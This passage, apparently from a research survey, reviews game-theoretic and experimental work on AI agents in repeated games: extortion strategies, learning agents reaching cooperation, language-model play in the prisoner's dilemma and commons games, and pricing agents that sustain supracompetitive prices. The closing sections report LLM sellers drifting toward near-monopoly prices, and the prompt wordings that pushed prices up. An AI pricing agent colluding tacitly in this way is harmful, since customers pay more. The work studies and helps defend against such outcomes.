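| Last round | Agent 1's gain over 1 | Agent 2's gain over 1 | Agent 1's gain minus three times agent 2's | Agent 1's next probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only agent 1 cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only agent 2 cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
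| Neither cooperated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Press and Dyson's proof uses determinants, but a shorter argument also shows why this works. Agent 1's last move counts as 1 if it cooperated and 0 if it defected. The strategy changes this number, on average, by 1/26 of the value in the fourth column. Over a long game the changes must average zero, because agent 1's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever. The fourth column must therefore average zero too, so agent 1's gain is three times agent 2's.

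Agent 2 can still decide how large both gains are. If it always defects, both agents average 1. If it always cooperates, agent 1 cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds, so agent 1 averages about 3.73 and agent 2 about 1.91. An agent 2 that learns to raise its own payoff will therefore tend to cooperate more over time, and agent 1 will gain three times as much as agent 2 from each improvement. Press and Dyson ran ten simulations with an extortion factor of 5, in which agent 2 improved its strategy in small steps. Agent 2 ended up cooperating fully in all ten, though they didn't prove that this always happens.

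An agent that realises it is being extorted can instead refuse to cooperate, which lowers both agents' payoffs, in the hope that the extorter will settle for less. This is useless if the extorter has fixed its strategy and isn't monitoring the game. People seem to give in under similar conditions. In laboratory games reported in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, an extorting computer program earned more than a generous one when the game was long and the participants knew they were playing a computer.

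If both agents use the extortion strategy in the table, each one's gain must be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. Two extorters with fixed strategies therefore end up in mutual defection. Agents that extort each other can reach a better outcome only if they keep adapting.

### From mutual extortion to cooperation

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports that adapting agents can turn mutual extortion into cooperation without the specialized methods of opponent shaping. The agents are sequence models, neural networks that read the history of a game and choose the next move. They can adapt to an opponent quickly within a game, through in-context learning, and more slowly between games, as training changes their weights. Other agents can therefore exploit an agent's fast learning while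 it slowly learns to exploit them.

The agents played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each scored 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it scored 2 and the other scored −1. Each agent played half of its training games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. The fixed strategy was defined by five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent was not told which kind of opponent it faced and had to infer this from the moves.

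Weis and colleagues trained some agents with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning method that makes a move more likely if it turned out better than expected. They trained others with their own method, predictive policy improvement (PPI). A PPI agent learns to predict how whole games unfold, simulates the next 15 rounds after each possible move, and shifts towards moves that lead to higher payoffs. Its training began with 200,000 games between random fixed strategies. With both methods, agents trained in the mixed pool converged to cooperation with each other across ten random seeds.

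To find out why, the researchers rebuilt the process in three steps.

1. They trained a PPI agent only against the random fixed strategies. When it then met particular strategies, it quickly identified a good response to each within a single game.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, by exploiting its habit of adapting to whatever it faced. The frozen agent cooperated on unfair terms.
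3. They took two agents that had learned extortion and trained them against each other. Within a game, each one's pressure made the other cooperate more. Training then reinforced this behaviour, and over many games both became more cooperative.

In the full experiment, which combines these steps, the fixed strategies keep the agents adaptable. This exposes them to extortion by other learners, and the pressure they put on each other moves them away from defection. Partway through training in the mixed pool, agents opened games by trying to extort their partner, and cooperation rose later in the same game. They mostly defected once they recognised that their partner was playing a fixed strategy that wouldn't reciprocate.

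Two ablations, tests that remove one part of a system, support this explanation. In one, Weis and colleagues told the agents at the start of each game what kind of opponent they faced, including the exact probabilities of any fixed strategy. In the other, they removed the fixed strategies and trained each agent only against another learner. Both times, the agents ended up in mutual defection. Neither setup required them to work out who the opponent was, so they did not need to develop the adaptability that makes extortion possible.

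### How far the result reaches

The evidence for the separate steps is weaker than for the overall result. When Weis and colleagues repeated the third step with A2C agents, the pairs first moved towards cooperation, but some later fell back to defection, depending on the random seed. They attribute this to unstable training. They also searched for the best A2C settings separately for each experiment, so another team using one standard configuration might see cooperation less often. For PPI, the ablation without fixed strategies also replaced the initial training games with random moves, which makes it hard to tell which change caused the collapse. The A2C version of the ablation doesn't have this problem.

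Weis and colleagues got all of these results in one small game, with the benefit of cooperating fixed at twice its cost. In Wolfe and Plotkin's populations, cooperation became less common as its benefit shrank relative to its cost, and at some ratios no amount of variation in learning speed could sustain it. Weis and colleagues' game also had a fixed length, so by the argument from the last round, fully rational agents would defect throughout. The researchers consider 100 rounds long enough for small networks to behave as if the game were endless. Their networks summarised the history in 128 numbers, and a larger model that could keep track of the round might learn to defect near the end.

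The researchers also chose the training pool deliberately, and the ablations show that the results depend heavily on it. Companies that train agents to negotiate have no obvious reason to spend half of the training on random strategies. They may also want their agents to know whom they are dealing with, but in this experiment that knowledge led to defection. Weis and colleagues prove that PPI training has a resting point, at least locally, where each agent's model fits the games that its own behaviour helps to produce. Like the folk theorem, the proof does not establish whether this resting point is cooperative.

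The game also carries out every move exactly as chosen, while real agents can make unintended moves or misread each other. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) studies a different kind of agent, which tries to infer whether its partner is hostile. When two such agents play each other, one may mistake an accidental defection for hostility and retaliate. The other correctly reads the retaliation as hostile and responds in kind, and the pair can slide from cooperation into lasting conflict. The same agent recovers against tit-for-tat, because tit-for-tat doesn't form beliefs about its partner.

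Weis and colleagues think their result offers a scalable way to get cooperation between foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI agents, because these models already learn in context and train on varied data. But in their experiment, reaching cooperation also required the agents' weights to keep changing as they played each other. An agent that adapts within a conversation but has fixed weights is in the same position as the frozen agent in the second step, which an opponent learned to extort.

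## Do language model agents reach an equilibrium over repeated rounds?

Language model agents often settle into a regular pattern of play, but the pattern isn't always an equilibrium, and it varies greatly with the prompt and the model. Most of these agents learn about each other only from the record of past rounds in their context. The closest theory, from economics, concerns players who form beliefs about each other's strategies.

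### Learning the other agent's strategy

An agent that uses fictitious play ignores that the other agent is also learning. It can avoid this mistake by forming beliefs about the other agent's whole strategy. A strategy in a repeated game specifies what to do after every possible history, so even an agent that keeps adapting is following one fixed rule, which the other agent can try to work out.

Suppose agent 1 in the prisoner's dilemma assigns a probability of 1/3 to each of three strategies agent 2 might use: always defect, tit-for-tat (cooperating first and then copying agent 1's last move) and grim trigger. If agent 2 cooperates in the first round, Bayes' rule eliminates "always defect" and raises the other two to 1/2 each. They stay at 1/2 for as long as both agents cooperate, because both strategies lead to the same moves. During that time, agent 1 forecasts agent 2's moves correctly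 without learning which of the two strategies it uses.

Kang builds on a theorem that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 about players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and best-respond to them. If those beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that no player gives zero probability to anything that can happen in actual play, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Under this condition, the players' forecasts eventually become accurate, and players who forecast accurately and respond optimally have no reason to change what they are doing.

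John Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that the two requirements often conflict. A player's best response to a list of simple strategies may be a more complicated strategy that is missing from the other player's list. Adding that strategy to the other player's list changes the other player's beliefs and therefore its best response, which may now be missing from the first player's list. If players must predict and respond well after every possible history, including histories that never occur, there may be no beliefs that satisfy both requirements.

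Thomas Norman's 2022 answer is that players need to predict and respond well only along the path that play actually takes. This removes the conflict except in a class called MM\* games. In an MM\* game, whichever action an agent picks, the other agent's best reply leaves it with less than its minimax payoff, and this holds for every agent. Matching Pennies, with 1 for winning and 0 for losing, is an MM\* game because the best reply leaves an agent with 0, while its minimax payoff is 1/2. The prisoner's dilemma is not, because an agent that defects and meets defection gets 1, exactly its minimax payoff.

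### Responding to a single guess

A best response to a set of beliefs has to weigh every strategy the other agent might be using. Kang argues that language models don't do this, citing experiments in which their choices look more like random draws than calculated optima. Kang's theorem therefore covers agents that follow a simpler procedure, called posterior-sampling best response:

1. Draw one possible strategy of the other agent at random, according to the current probabilities.
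2. Play a best response to that strategy for the rest of the game.

With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, this lowers the agent's payoff by at most the probability that two independent draws from its beliefs would give different strategies. If it assigns probability 0.9 to one strategy and 0.1 to another, the limit is 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18. The limit shrinks as the evidence comes to favour one strategy. Uncertainty between two strategies does not lower the payoff if both would give the agent the same payoffs whatever it did.

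Kang proves that when every agent follows this procedure, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the remaining game and stays close. The proof assumes that each agent's list of possible strategies is finite and includes the other agent's true strategy. Play must also produce enough evidence to rule out every listed strategy that would call for different decisions. The agents must see each other's moves and carry out the plans they choose, and the game can't be MM\*. The theorem doesn't establish how many rounds this takes.

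When both agents use the procedure, it is hard to ensure that each agent's list includes the other's true strategy. Agent 2 is then guessing what agent 1 is doing and responding to that guess, not following tit-for-tat or any other simple rule. To include that strategy, agent 1's list would have to describe agent 2's own list, its probabilities and how agent 2 updates them. This is close to Nachbar's original difficulty, and the theorem simply assumes that the true strategy is on the list.

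Gathering the evidence can also lower an agent's payoff. Suppose agent 1 is unsure whether agent 2 is playing tit-for-tat or grim trigger, with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. If the discount factor is 0.9, cooperation is the best response to both, so it doesn't matter which one agent 1 draws. If the discount factor is 0.6, the best response to tit-for-tat is to defect every other round, which is worth about 7.8 in total, compared with 7.5 for steady cooperation. Agent 1 will therefore defect if it draws tit-for-tat. If agent 2 is playing grim trigger, agent 1 learns this only by defecting, which ends cooperation for good.

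Kang also analyses agents that look one round ahead, each predicting the other agent's next move and choosing the best reply to it. If their predictions become accurate, they eventually play an equilibrium of the single round. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection. To cooperate, an agent has to consider how its move will affect what the other agent does in later rounds.

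### Five games with Qwen 3.5-27B

Kang tested the theory on Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model from February 2026. Two fresh copies played each other in five games without exchanging messages.

| Game | Equilibrium of one round | Cooperative path |
|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | Both choose the same option, though each prefers a different one | Both keep to one option or take turns |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both defect | Both cooperate |
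| Promotions | Both firms run a promotion | The firms take turns running one |
| Samaritan | The helper helps and the recipient shirks | The helper helps and the recipient works |
| Lemons | The seller offers low quality and the buyer refuses | The seller offers high quality and the buyer buys |

Each run lasted at least 200 rounds. After that, each round had a 0.75 probability of being followed by another, so the agents had no certain last round to plan for. Kang ran each game 20 times with each of three procedures. In the first, the model chose a move directly, with its built-in reasoning switched off. In the second, the model predicted the other agent's next move before choosing its own, a method that Akata, Schulz and colleagues call social chain-of-thought prompting in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025). In the third, the model picked a likely strategy for the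 other agent from a list, and a planning routine then simulated several candidate replies against it and selected the best.

The table shows how often play in rounds 190 to 200 matched either kind of equilibrium, and how often it matched one cooperative path named in the prompt. The ranges cover the five games.

| Procedure | Any equilibrium | Named path | Any equilibrium, payoffs unknown | Named path, payoffs unknown |
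|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose directly | 100%, but 0% in Lemons | 0% | 69–100% | 0–10% |
| Predict, then act | 100% | 0% | 60–100% | 0–15% |
| Sample, then respond | 100% | 99.5–100% | 90.5–100% | 73–79% |

The first measure is easy to satisfy. In the prisoner's dilemma, two of the four possible outcomes, mutual defection and mutual cooperation, satisfy it. It also depends only on the agents' moves, so two agents that would cooperate no matter what would score 100%, although either could gain by defecting. Kang thinks most of the agents had simply reached the equilibrium of a single round. The exception was Lemons with direct choice, where the buyer must have either accepted low quality or refused high quality in every round counted.

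The named path is a much stricter test, but in all three procedures the prompt described the path and told each agent to expect the other to follow it. Kang therefore treats the result as evidence that an agent can carry out a cooperative plan once it has favourable beliefs. The result does not show whether two agents would find the plan by themselves. The successful procedure also relied heavily on its planning routine, and none of the three used the model's ordinary reasoning mode.

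The one-step procedure's failure fits the theory in four of the games, where following the path means giving up something in the current round. The failure is more puzzling in Battle of the Sexes, because every step of the path is already an equilibrium of the single round. An agent that expects its partner to follow the path therefore does best by following it too.

In another experiment, the agents did not know the payoffs and had to infer them from noisy private readings. The sampling agents had a list of possible payoff tables that included the true one. They still followed the named path in roughly three quarters of the rounds, far more often than the other agents did.

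### The prisoner's dilemma with a known end

Akata and colleagues told their agents that each game would last ten rounds. They tested GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 70B and two older OpenAI models, all from 2022 or 2023. In their prisoner's dilemma, both players scored 8 if they cooperated and 5 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 10 and the cooperator scored 0.

Two copies of GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds and earned 80 points each. Both did well, but this isn't an equilibrium, because either copy could have earned 82 by defecting alone in the last round. When GPT-4 met a program that defected once and then always cooperated, it cooperated in the first round and defected in the other nine, finishing with 90 points to the program's 10. If GPT-4 had kept cooperating, it would have earned 72.

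GPT-4 looks successful here because the study scored each model by its own points. A measure of joint payoff would favour a more forgiving player. GPT-4's behaviour also depended on what Akata and colleagues told it about the other player. When they told it in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected throughout. When they told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it went back to cooperating after a defection.

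In theory, cooperation should depend heavily on how likely the game is to continue. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 did not adjust its play for the last round or for different probabilities that the game would continue. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reviews similar evidence from other language models. These models cooperated at high rates, mostly through unconditional cooperation or tit-for-tat, regardless of whether the game was likely to continue or whether cooperation had high payoffs.

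Some newer models do respond to the last round. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. The models played each other as well as fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat and always defecting. Three patterns appeared across the ten-round cooperation games:

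- Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost always in the first round and still did so 57% of the time in the last.
- Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time at the start and more than half the time up to round nine, then never in round ten.
- GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round.

Only GPT-5 Nano's behaviour comes close to the equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma with a known end. In that equilibrium both agents always defect and earn 10 each over ten rounds, while two agents that cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last earn 28 each. Gemini 3 Pro's pattern is a sensible response to a partner that keeps cooperating until the end. But if two such agents each expect the other to defect in round ten, each does better by defecting in round nine too, and the same reasoning then applies to every earlier round.

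Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, since they cited fairness in their written reasoning even in the last round. It's also possible that they don't apply backward induction, the method of reasoning from the last round to the first, and Affonso's experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Agreeing on whose preference wins

In Battle of the Sexes, both agents gain by choosing the same option, but each prefers a different one, so the difficulty is in choosing between two equilibria. In Akata and colleagues' version, when both agents chose the same option, the one who preferred it scored 10 and the other scored 7. If they failed to match, both scored 0. People who play this game repeatedly often learn to take turns.

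GPT-4 did not reach an equilibrium. Against a program that alternated between the options, it kept choosing its preferred option and matched the program only half the time. It could predict the pattern but evidently didn't use its predictions to choose its own moves. When the researchers asked it to predict the program's next move, it was correct from round five onwards, and from round three when it judged the same game as an outside observer.

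Asking GPT-4 to make a prediction before each move raised its rate of matching the alternating program from 50% to 80%. Two copies of ordinary GPT-4 matched each other 60% of the time, while two copies that predicted first matched every time, but always on the option that the first player preferred. They had reached an equilibrium in which one earned 10 a round and the other earned 7.

Later models varied widely. *FAIRGAME* (2025) compared four models from 2024 in a repeated Battle of the Sexes. By the end of the games, Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly and GPT-4o moderately well, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. Affonso found much smaller differences across a wider set of coordination games, where all 25 models scored between 0.62 and 0.85. The models also came close to equilibrium play in Matching Pennies.

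### Bids, quantities and the wording of the prompt

The prompt alone can move agents from equilibrium play to cooperation. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, studied agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from February 2026. In one of their games, two agents bid for shares of a resource. Each receives a share in proportion to its bid and pays what it bid. If both value the whole resource at 2, an agent that bids x against a bid of y earns

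2x/(x + y) − x.

At the Nash equilibrium, both agents bid 0.5 and earn 0.5. If both bid 0.1 instead, each still gets half the resource but earns 0.9. Each then has an incentive to bid more, because bidding 0.35 against 0.1 earns about 1.2.

When Yao and colleagues told the agents to maximise their profit in the current round only, play converged to the Nash equilibrium, apart from small random deviations. When the researchers asked for the highest total over many rounds and gave no further advice, the agents changed their actions very slowly, and the outcome depended on where they started. If the prompt left out the number of rounds, the agents seemed to switch at random between short-term and long-term play.

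The agents cooperated when their prompt included an explanation of why lower bids would benefit everyone, along with advice to signal with a low bid, match low bids from the other agent and punish exploitation. In three successive trials of ten rounds, two agents moved towards the highest possible joint payoff. As in Kang's second experiment, the agents received a description of the plan along with the task. The result is weak evidence that Gemini cooperates whenever it has several rounds to play.

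The other game was a Cournot game, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. In one experiment, a firm that produces x while its rival produces y earns x(15 − x − y). At the Nash equilibrium, each firm produces 5 units and earns 25. If both cut production to 3.75, each earns about 28.1, but customers pay a higher price.

Both agents began with an output of 5. One cut its output to 4 in the second round, and the other followed in the third. By the fifth round both were at 3.75. Yao and colleagues then forced one agent's output up to 5.625 to test what would happen if the cooperation broke down. The other agent responded by producing 5, but returned to 3.75 after its rival made a large cut. Near the end of a game, the agents stopped restricting their output. One raised its output to 4.5 in round nine, and in the last round an agent chose exactly the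 quantity that maximised its own profit.

Yao and colleagues model this behaviour by assuming that each agent maximises its own profit plus θ times the other's. Two identical firms then settle at 15/(3 + θ) units each, or 5 when θ is 0 and 3.75 when θ is 1. A second weight penalises differences between the agents' actions. The researchers recalculate both weights from each round's moves, so the model can fit almost any sequence after the fact. It summarises the change from selfish to cooperative play neatly, but no one has yet tested whether it can predict play.

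Cooperation also depended on what the agents could see and how alike they were. With more than two agents, cooperation emerged when each could observe every other agent's action. When they saw only the total, they behaved erratically, even though the total was enough to calculate their own profits. Once the agents differed greatly in how much they valued the good, they abruptly stopped cooperating and played close to their best responses. In their written reasoning, the agents relied heavily on ideas of fairness and assumed that the others were like themselves, which may explain these results.

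### A shared lake

In GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), a group of agents shares a renewable resource, such as the fish in a lake. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a version in which the agents exchange no messages. The lake holds up to 100 units, and in each round every agent privately names an amount to take. Whatever remains doubles, up to 100, and the stock collapses if it falls below 5. The game lasts at most 12 rounds.

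Five agents that take 10 each leave 50 units, which grow back to 100, so they can repeat this for the whole game. If one of them takes 20 instead, the remaining 40 grow back to only 80. To refill the lake, the group can take only 30 in the next round rather than 50. The greedy agent gains 10 and then loses 4 if the group shares the shortfall equally.

Restraint makes sense only if the other agents show it too. If four agents each ask for the whole lake, nothing will be left to grow back, so the fifth can do no better than ask for it as well. Emptying the lake in the first round is therefore an equilibrium, though a terrible one. Selfish agents that knew which round was last would also empty it in the first round. A unit left in the second-to-last round becomes two units in the last, but with five agents sharing equally, the agent that left it gets back only 0.4 units. No agent would therefore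 leave anything in that round, and the same argument then applies to every earlier round.

When GovSim was introduced in 2024, most models tested exhausted the resource, often in the first round, and none sustained it in more than 54% of runs. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the standard game as alternating between harvests and open discussion. The agents could therefore talk to each other, but this evidently didn't prevent most of the collapses.

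*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of GovSim's failures to models not reasoning through the long-term consequences of what they took. It also cites an experiment in which agents managed a shared resource better when they explicitly considered the future. On this view, the agents took too much because they didn't think ahead, not because they were following the bleak equilibrium argument, and a more capable model would notice the problem.

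But better reasoning can also make agents less cooperative. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models with and without explicit reasoning in six games about cooperation and punishment. The reasoning models cooperated less and were less willing to enforce norms. In repeated play, groups with more reasoning models earned less overall. GovSim's creators found something similar in a public-goods game where agents could choose to join an institution that punished free-riders. Most reasoning models stayed out, and both they and their groups received lower payoffs.

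The two sets of results are compatible because the games reward different kinds of reasoning. At the lake, an agent that thinks ahead sees that an empty lake will hurt it too. In a public-goods game, each unit an agent contributes might return 0.4 units to each of four members. The group receives 1.6 units in total, but the contributor gets back less than it gave, as an agent that reasons carefully about a single round will see. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reviews research that found capable models sometimes fail to coordinate even when there is no such loss.

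### Differences between models

Even with the same game and prompt, cooperation can vary greatly between models. In Affonso's prisoner's dilemma, average cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's four larger models all fell between 69% and 71.5%, while its two smaller Haiku models were at about 40%. Affonso concludes that the company behind a model predicts its cooperation better than its size, reasoning ability or generation. But the company is not much of a guide for Google's models, which ranged from 8% to 57%, or OpenAI's, which ranged from 1.5% to 54%.

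Newer models aren't consistently more or less cooperative. The cooperation rate rose from 8.3% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, but fell from 50.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, nearly as often as GPT-4o Mini, so the decline may have more to do with OpenAI's smallest models than with the company's training in general.

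Older results are just as mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes 100-round games in which Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated at least as much as a typical person, whereas GPT-4 was unforgiving. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, tested five small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. These models generally cooperated more than people did, especially when partners changed each round. People had little chance to build a relationship in that setting and cooperated only 28.5% of the time, while several of the models cooperated more than 80% of the time, even though the prompt told them their opponent would change.

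The newest models in these experiments date from early 2026, and cooperation has changed so much between generations that the results are a poor guide to later models. A routine upgrade could change the outcome for a company whose agent deals repeatedly with the same partners. An agent that moved from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini with the same instructions would go from cooperating about half the time to almost never.

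## Do competing pricing agents settle on high or low prices?

Competing pricing agents can settle on either high or low prices, depending on how they learn, what they can see of each other's prices and how far ahead they look. Two sellers of similar products have conflicting objectives because each wants the other's customers. But both earn more if both keep prices high, in which case their customers pay more.

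### Why sellers undercut each other

Economists call competition through prices Bertrand competition, after Joseph Bertrand, who described it in 1883. In the simplest version the goods are identical, so every customer buys from the cheapest seller, and sellers tied for the lowest price split the market.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, use a market of this kind. Each unit costs 0.10 to supply, customers buy 1,000 units a round at any price up to 0.36, and sellers choose among 21 prices spaced 0.013 apart. If two sellers both charge 0.36, each sells 500 units and earns 130. A seller that drops one step, to 0.347, sells all 1,000 units and earns 247. Its rival then has a reason to go lower still, and the undercutting stops only near cost. When both charge 0.126, each earns 13, and a seller gains nothing by dropping to 0.113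 because it would still earn 13. The equilibrium prices of a single round are 0.100, 0.113 and 0.126, and with finer steps the two above cost would be closer to it.

Real firms often charge well above cost, a mismatch that economists call the Bertrand paradox. Part of the explanation is that most goods aren't identical. A seller of a differentiated product keeps some customers even when it is more expensive. In the standard model, seller 1's share of potential customers is

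s₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1).

Here 2 is the quality of both products, the final 1 accounts for people who buy nothing, and 0.25 measures how different the products are. Each unit costs 1. Garra (2026) derives the two benchmark prices in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. At the one-round equilibrium, each seller charges 1 + 0.25/(1 − s), or 1.473. A monopolist that owned both products would charge 1 + 0.25/(1 − 2s), or 1.925, because it would still make a sale when a customer switched from one of its products to the other.

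Per potential customer, each seller earns about 0.22 when both charge the equilibrium price and 0.34 when both charge the monopoly price. If one seller charges the monopoly price of 1.925, the other does best to charge about 1.66, which earns it 0.41 and leaves its rival with 0.20. The payoffs are ranked as in the prisoner's dilemma, with charging a high price equivalent to cooperating.

### Q-learning sellers

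In 2020 Emilio Calvano and three co-authors put Q-learners in this differentiated market. The sellers exchanged no messages and were not told to collude, but their prices rose above the competitive level. Lee (2026) recounts in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that the sellers had learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price, much like the reward and punishment strategies that support cooperation in repeated games.

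Other economists questioned this interpretation. Two sellers may keep prices high because each has learned that a cut starts a price war, or because each stopped experimenting before finding that a cut would raise its profit. Q-learners usually explore less over time, so a seller that tries too few prices early on may never correct a mistaken estimate. Lee cites work by Abada and Lambin (2023) and by den Boer and colleagues (2022) showing that too little exploration can produce prices that merely look collusive. Asker and colleagues (2024) found that the outcome also depends on whether sellers learn from the profits they would have made at other prices. Customers pay the same either way, but better learning would remove only the high prices that result from a mistake. Sellers that correctly expect a price war would have no reason to change.

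Whether firms would use such sellers was also in doubt. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, point out that the sellers need long and costly training and that competitors can easily exploit them. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, trained a pair until the sellers' preferred prices had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds in a row. A shop that changed its prices daily would need more than 270 years for that many rounds.

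Field evidence suggests that pricing software can raise prices. Lee describes a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024), in which margins rose after both firms in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

### Seven learning rules in one market

Most standard learning rules end up near the competitive price if they run for long enough. Bichler and colleagues tested seven of them in the market with identical goods, pairing each rule with itself and with every other. They ran each pairing ten times for ten million rounds and let exploration fade over time. Prices ended in the competitive range in 25 of the 28 pairings.

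The pairs of sellers took very different lengths of time to reach competitive prices. Some of the rules use the rival's last price to calculate what every other price would have earned. When both sellers used such a rule, they settled within 10,000 rounds. When neither did, the median was about 640,000 rounds, and the slowest pair took about four million. Customers could therefore pay too much for a very long time in a market that is, in theory, heading for competitive prices.

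The clearest exception was UCB (upper confidence bound), a rule that picks the price with the highest average profit so far plus a bonus for prices it has rarely tried. Two UCB sellers stayed near the ceiling, at 0.343. This was far from a one-round equilibrium, because the two sellers' potential gains from undercutting added up to 217 per round. One plausible reason is that UCB makes no random choices. Two copies that start alike and break ties alike will always post the same price, so neither learns what undercutting alone would earn. The Q-learners that shared one table learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma for a similar reason.

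The other two exceptions involved PPO, a reinforcement learning method that maximises total reward over time. The market price ended at 0.166 when PPO played against UCB, and at 0.219 against a version of fictitious play that gives recent rounds more weight. PPO's other five pairings, including the one with itself, reached the competitive range, so aiming for long-run profit is evidently not enough to keep prices high.

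### Why the type of regret matters

*Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (Maiti, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that prices can depend on whether sellers avoid only external regret or also swap regret. External regret is how much more a seller would have earned by charging one fixed price throughout. Swap regret is how much more it would have earned by charging a different price every time it chose a particular one.

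Suppose two sellers have no costs, and one customer buys a single unit each round from the cheaper seller. Over eight rounds, the sellers always charge the same price as each other: 1 in four rounds, 2 in two rounds, 4 in one round and 8 in one round. Each makes half the sales and earns 10 in total. If one seller had instead charged a fixed price just under 8, it would have won one round. It would have won two rounds at just under 4, four at just under 2, and all eight at just under 1. Each of these prices would have earned it slightly less than 8 in total. No fixed price beats 10, so neither seller has any external regret, even though the average price of 2.5 is above their cost of zero.

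The sellers do have swap regret. Replacing 8 with 7.99 would have won the whole sale in that round and earned almost 4 more. Once a seller makes such corrections, it stops charging 8. Its rival then has a reason to undercut the next-highest price, and the sellers abandon the high prices one by one, starting from the top. Maiti and colleagues prove that when both sellers' swap regret vanishes, each earns at most about one price step per unit of demand in profit.

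Maiti and colleagues prove that high prices can last when sellers guarantee only low external regret, under any demand that doesn't rise with the price. For any such demand, some pair of these learners each earns at least 1/(4e²) of the monopoly profit, or about 3.4%. In their numerical examples with equal costs, the best outcome gave each seller roughly 37% of the monopoly profit. The theorem doesn't mean that a typical learner will reach such an outcome. In simulations by Bichler and colleagues, Exp3, a common rule that guarantees only low external regret, settled at 0.126 against itself.

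With two sellers, prices can stay high if one has low swap regret but the other guarantees only low external regret. With three or more sellers, two with low swap regret are enough to bring prices down. More competition also helps when no seller has low swap regret, because the highest profits that learners with low external regret can sustain fall exponentially with the number of sellers. In the numerical examples, those profits were negligible with more than five sellers.

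Both kinds of regret treat the rival's prices as fixed, so undercutting looks more profitable than it would be if the rival retaliated. This helps customers, because a seller that minimises swap regret lowers its prices when undercutting looks more profitable. A firm that cares only about profit may therefore prefer a pricing agent with higher swap regret.

### Language model sellers

Fish and colleagues replaced the Q-learners with language models, which can set prices without special training. In the main experiment, two copies of GPT-4 sold differentiated products for 300 rounds. Each copy saw both sellers' prices from the last 100 rounds along with its own sales and profits, and kept written notes from round to round. The researchers told each copy to maximise long-run profit. They did not mention collusion, reveal the demand formula or say that the competitor was also a computer program.

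Prices quickly rose above the competitive level and stayed there. How far they rose depended on a few words in the prompt. In one version, the agents were told not to take actions that would undermine profitability. In the other, they were invited to try risky or aggressive experiments and told that a seller usually sells more when it charges less than its competitor. Prices rose with both versions, but they rose more with the first, which led to profits close to a monopolist's. Fish and colleagues report that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

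To find the reason, the researchers rewound some games, replaced an agent's notes with notes from other runs that warned against a price war, and let the agent choose again. It chose substantially higher prices, which is good evidence that worry about price wars helps keep prices up. The researchers also found that agents tended to cut their prices after a rival did, but this is weaker evidence that they were punishing the rival. With the prompt that led to higher prices, a rival's cut of 10 cents was associated with a cut of only about 1 cent in the next round. A seller of differentiated goods that looked only one round ahead would also lower its price in response to a cheaper rival.

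### What the sellers can see

The same language model can keep prices high or drive them down, depending on how a firm connects it to the market. Bichler and colleagues compared two designs, both built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

"Raw-history" sellers follow Fish and colleagues' design. They read a record of the last 100 rounds, including the rival's prices, and post one price every round. "Summary" sellers act only every 25 or 50 rounds. They read a table showing how well each of their own prices has done, but not the rival's prices, and assign a probability to each of the 21 possible prices. Ordinary code then draws prices from this distribution until the next update. The summary design needs far fewer calls to the language model, so a firm that sells cheap goods might well prefer it.

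In the market with identical goods, pairs of raw-history sellers kept prices high. Customers received 15% of the gap between the cost and the most they were willing to pay, which implies an average price of about 0.32. Pairs of summary sellers soon moved into the competitive range, where customers received 95% of that gap.

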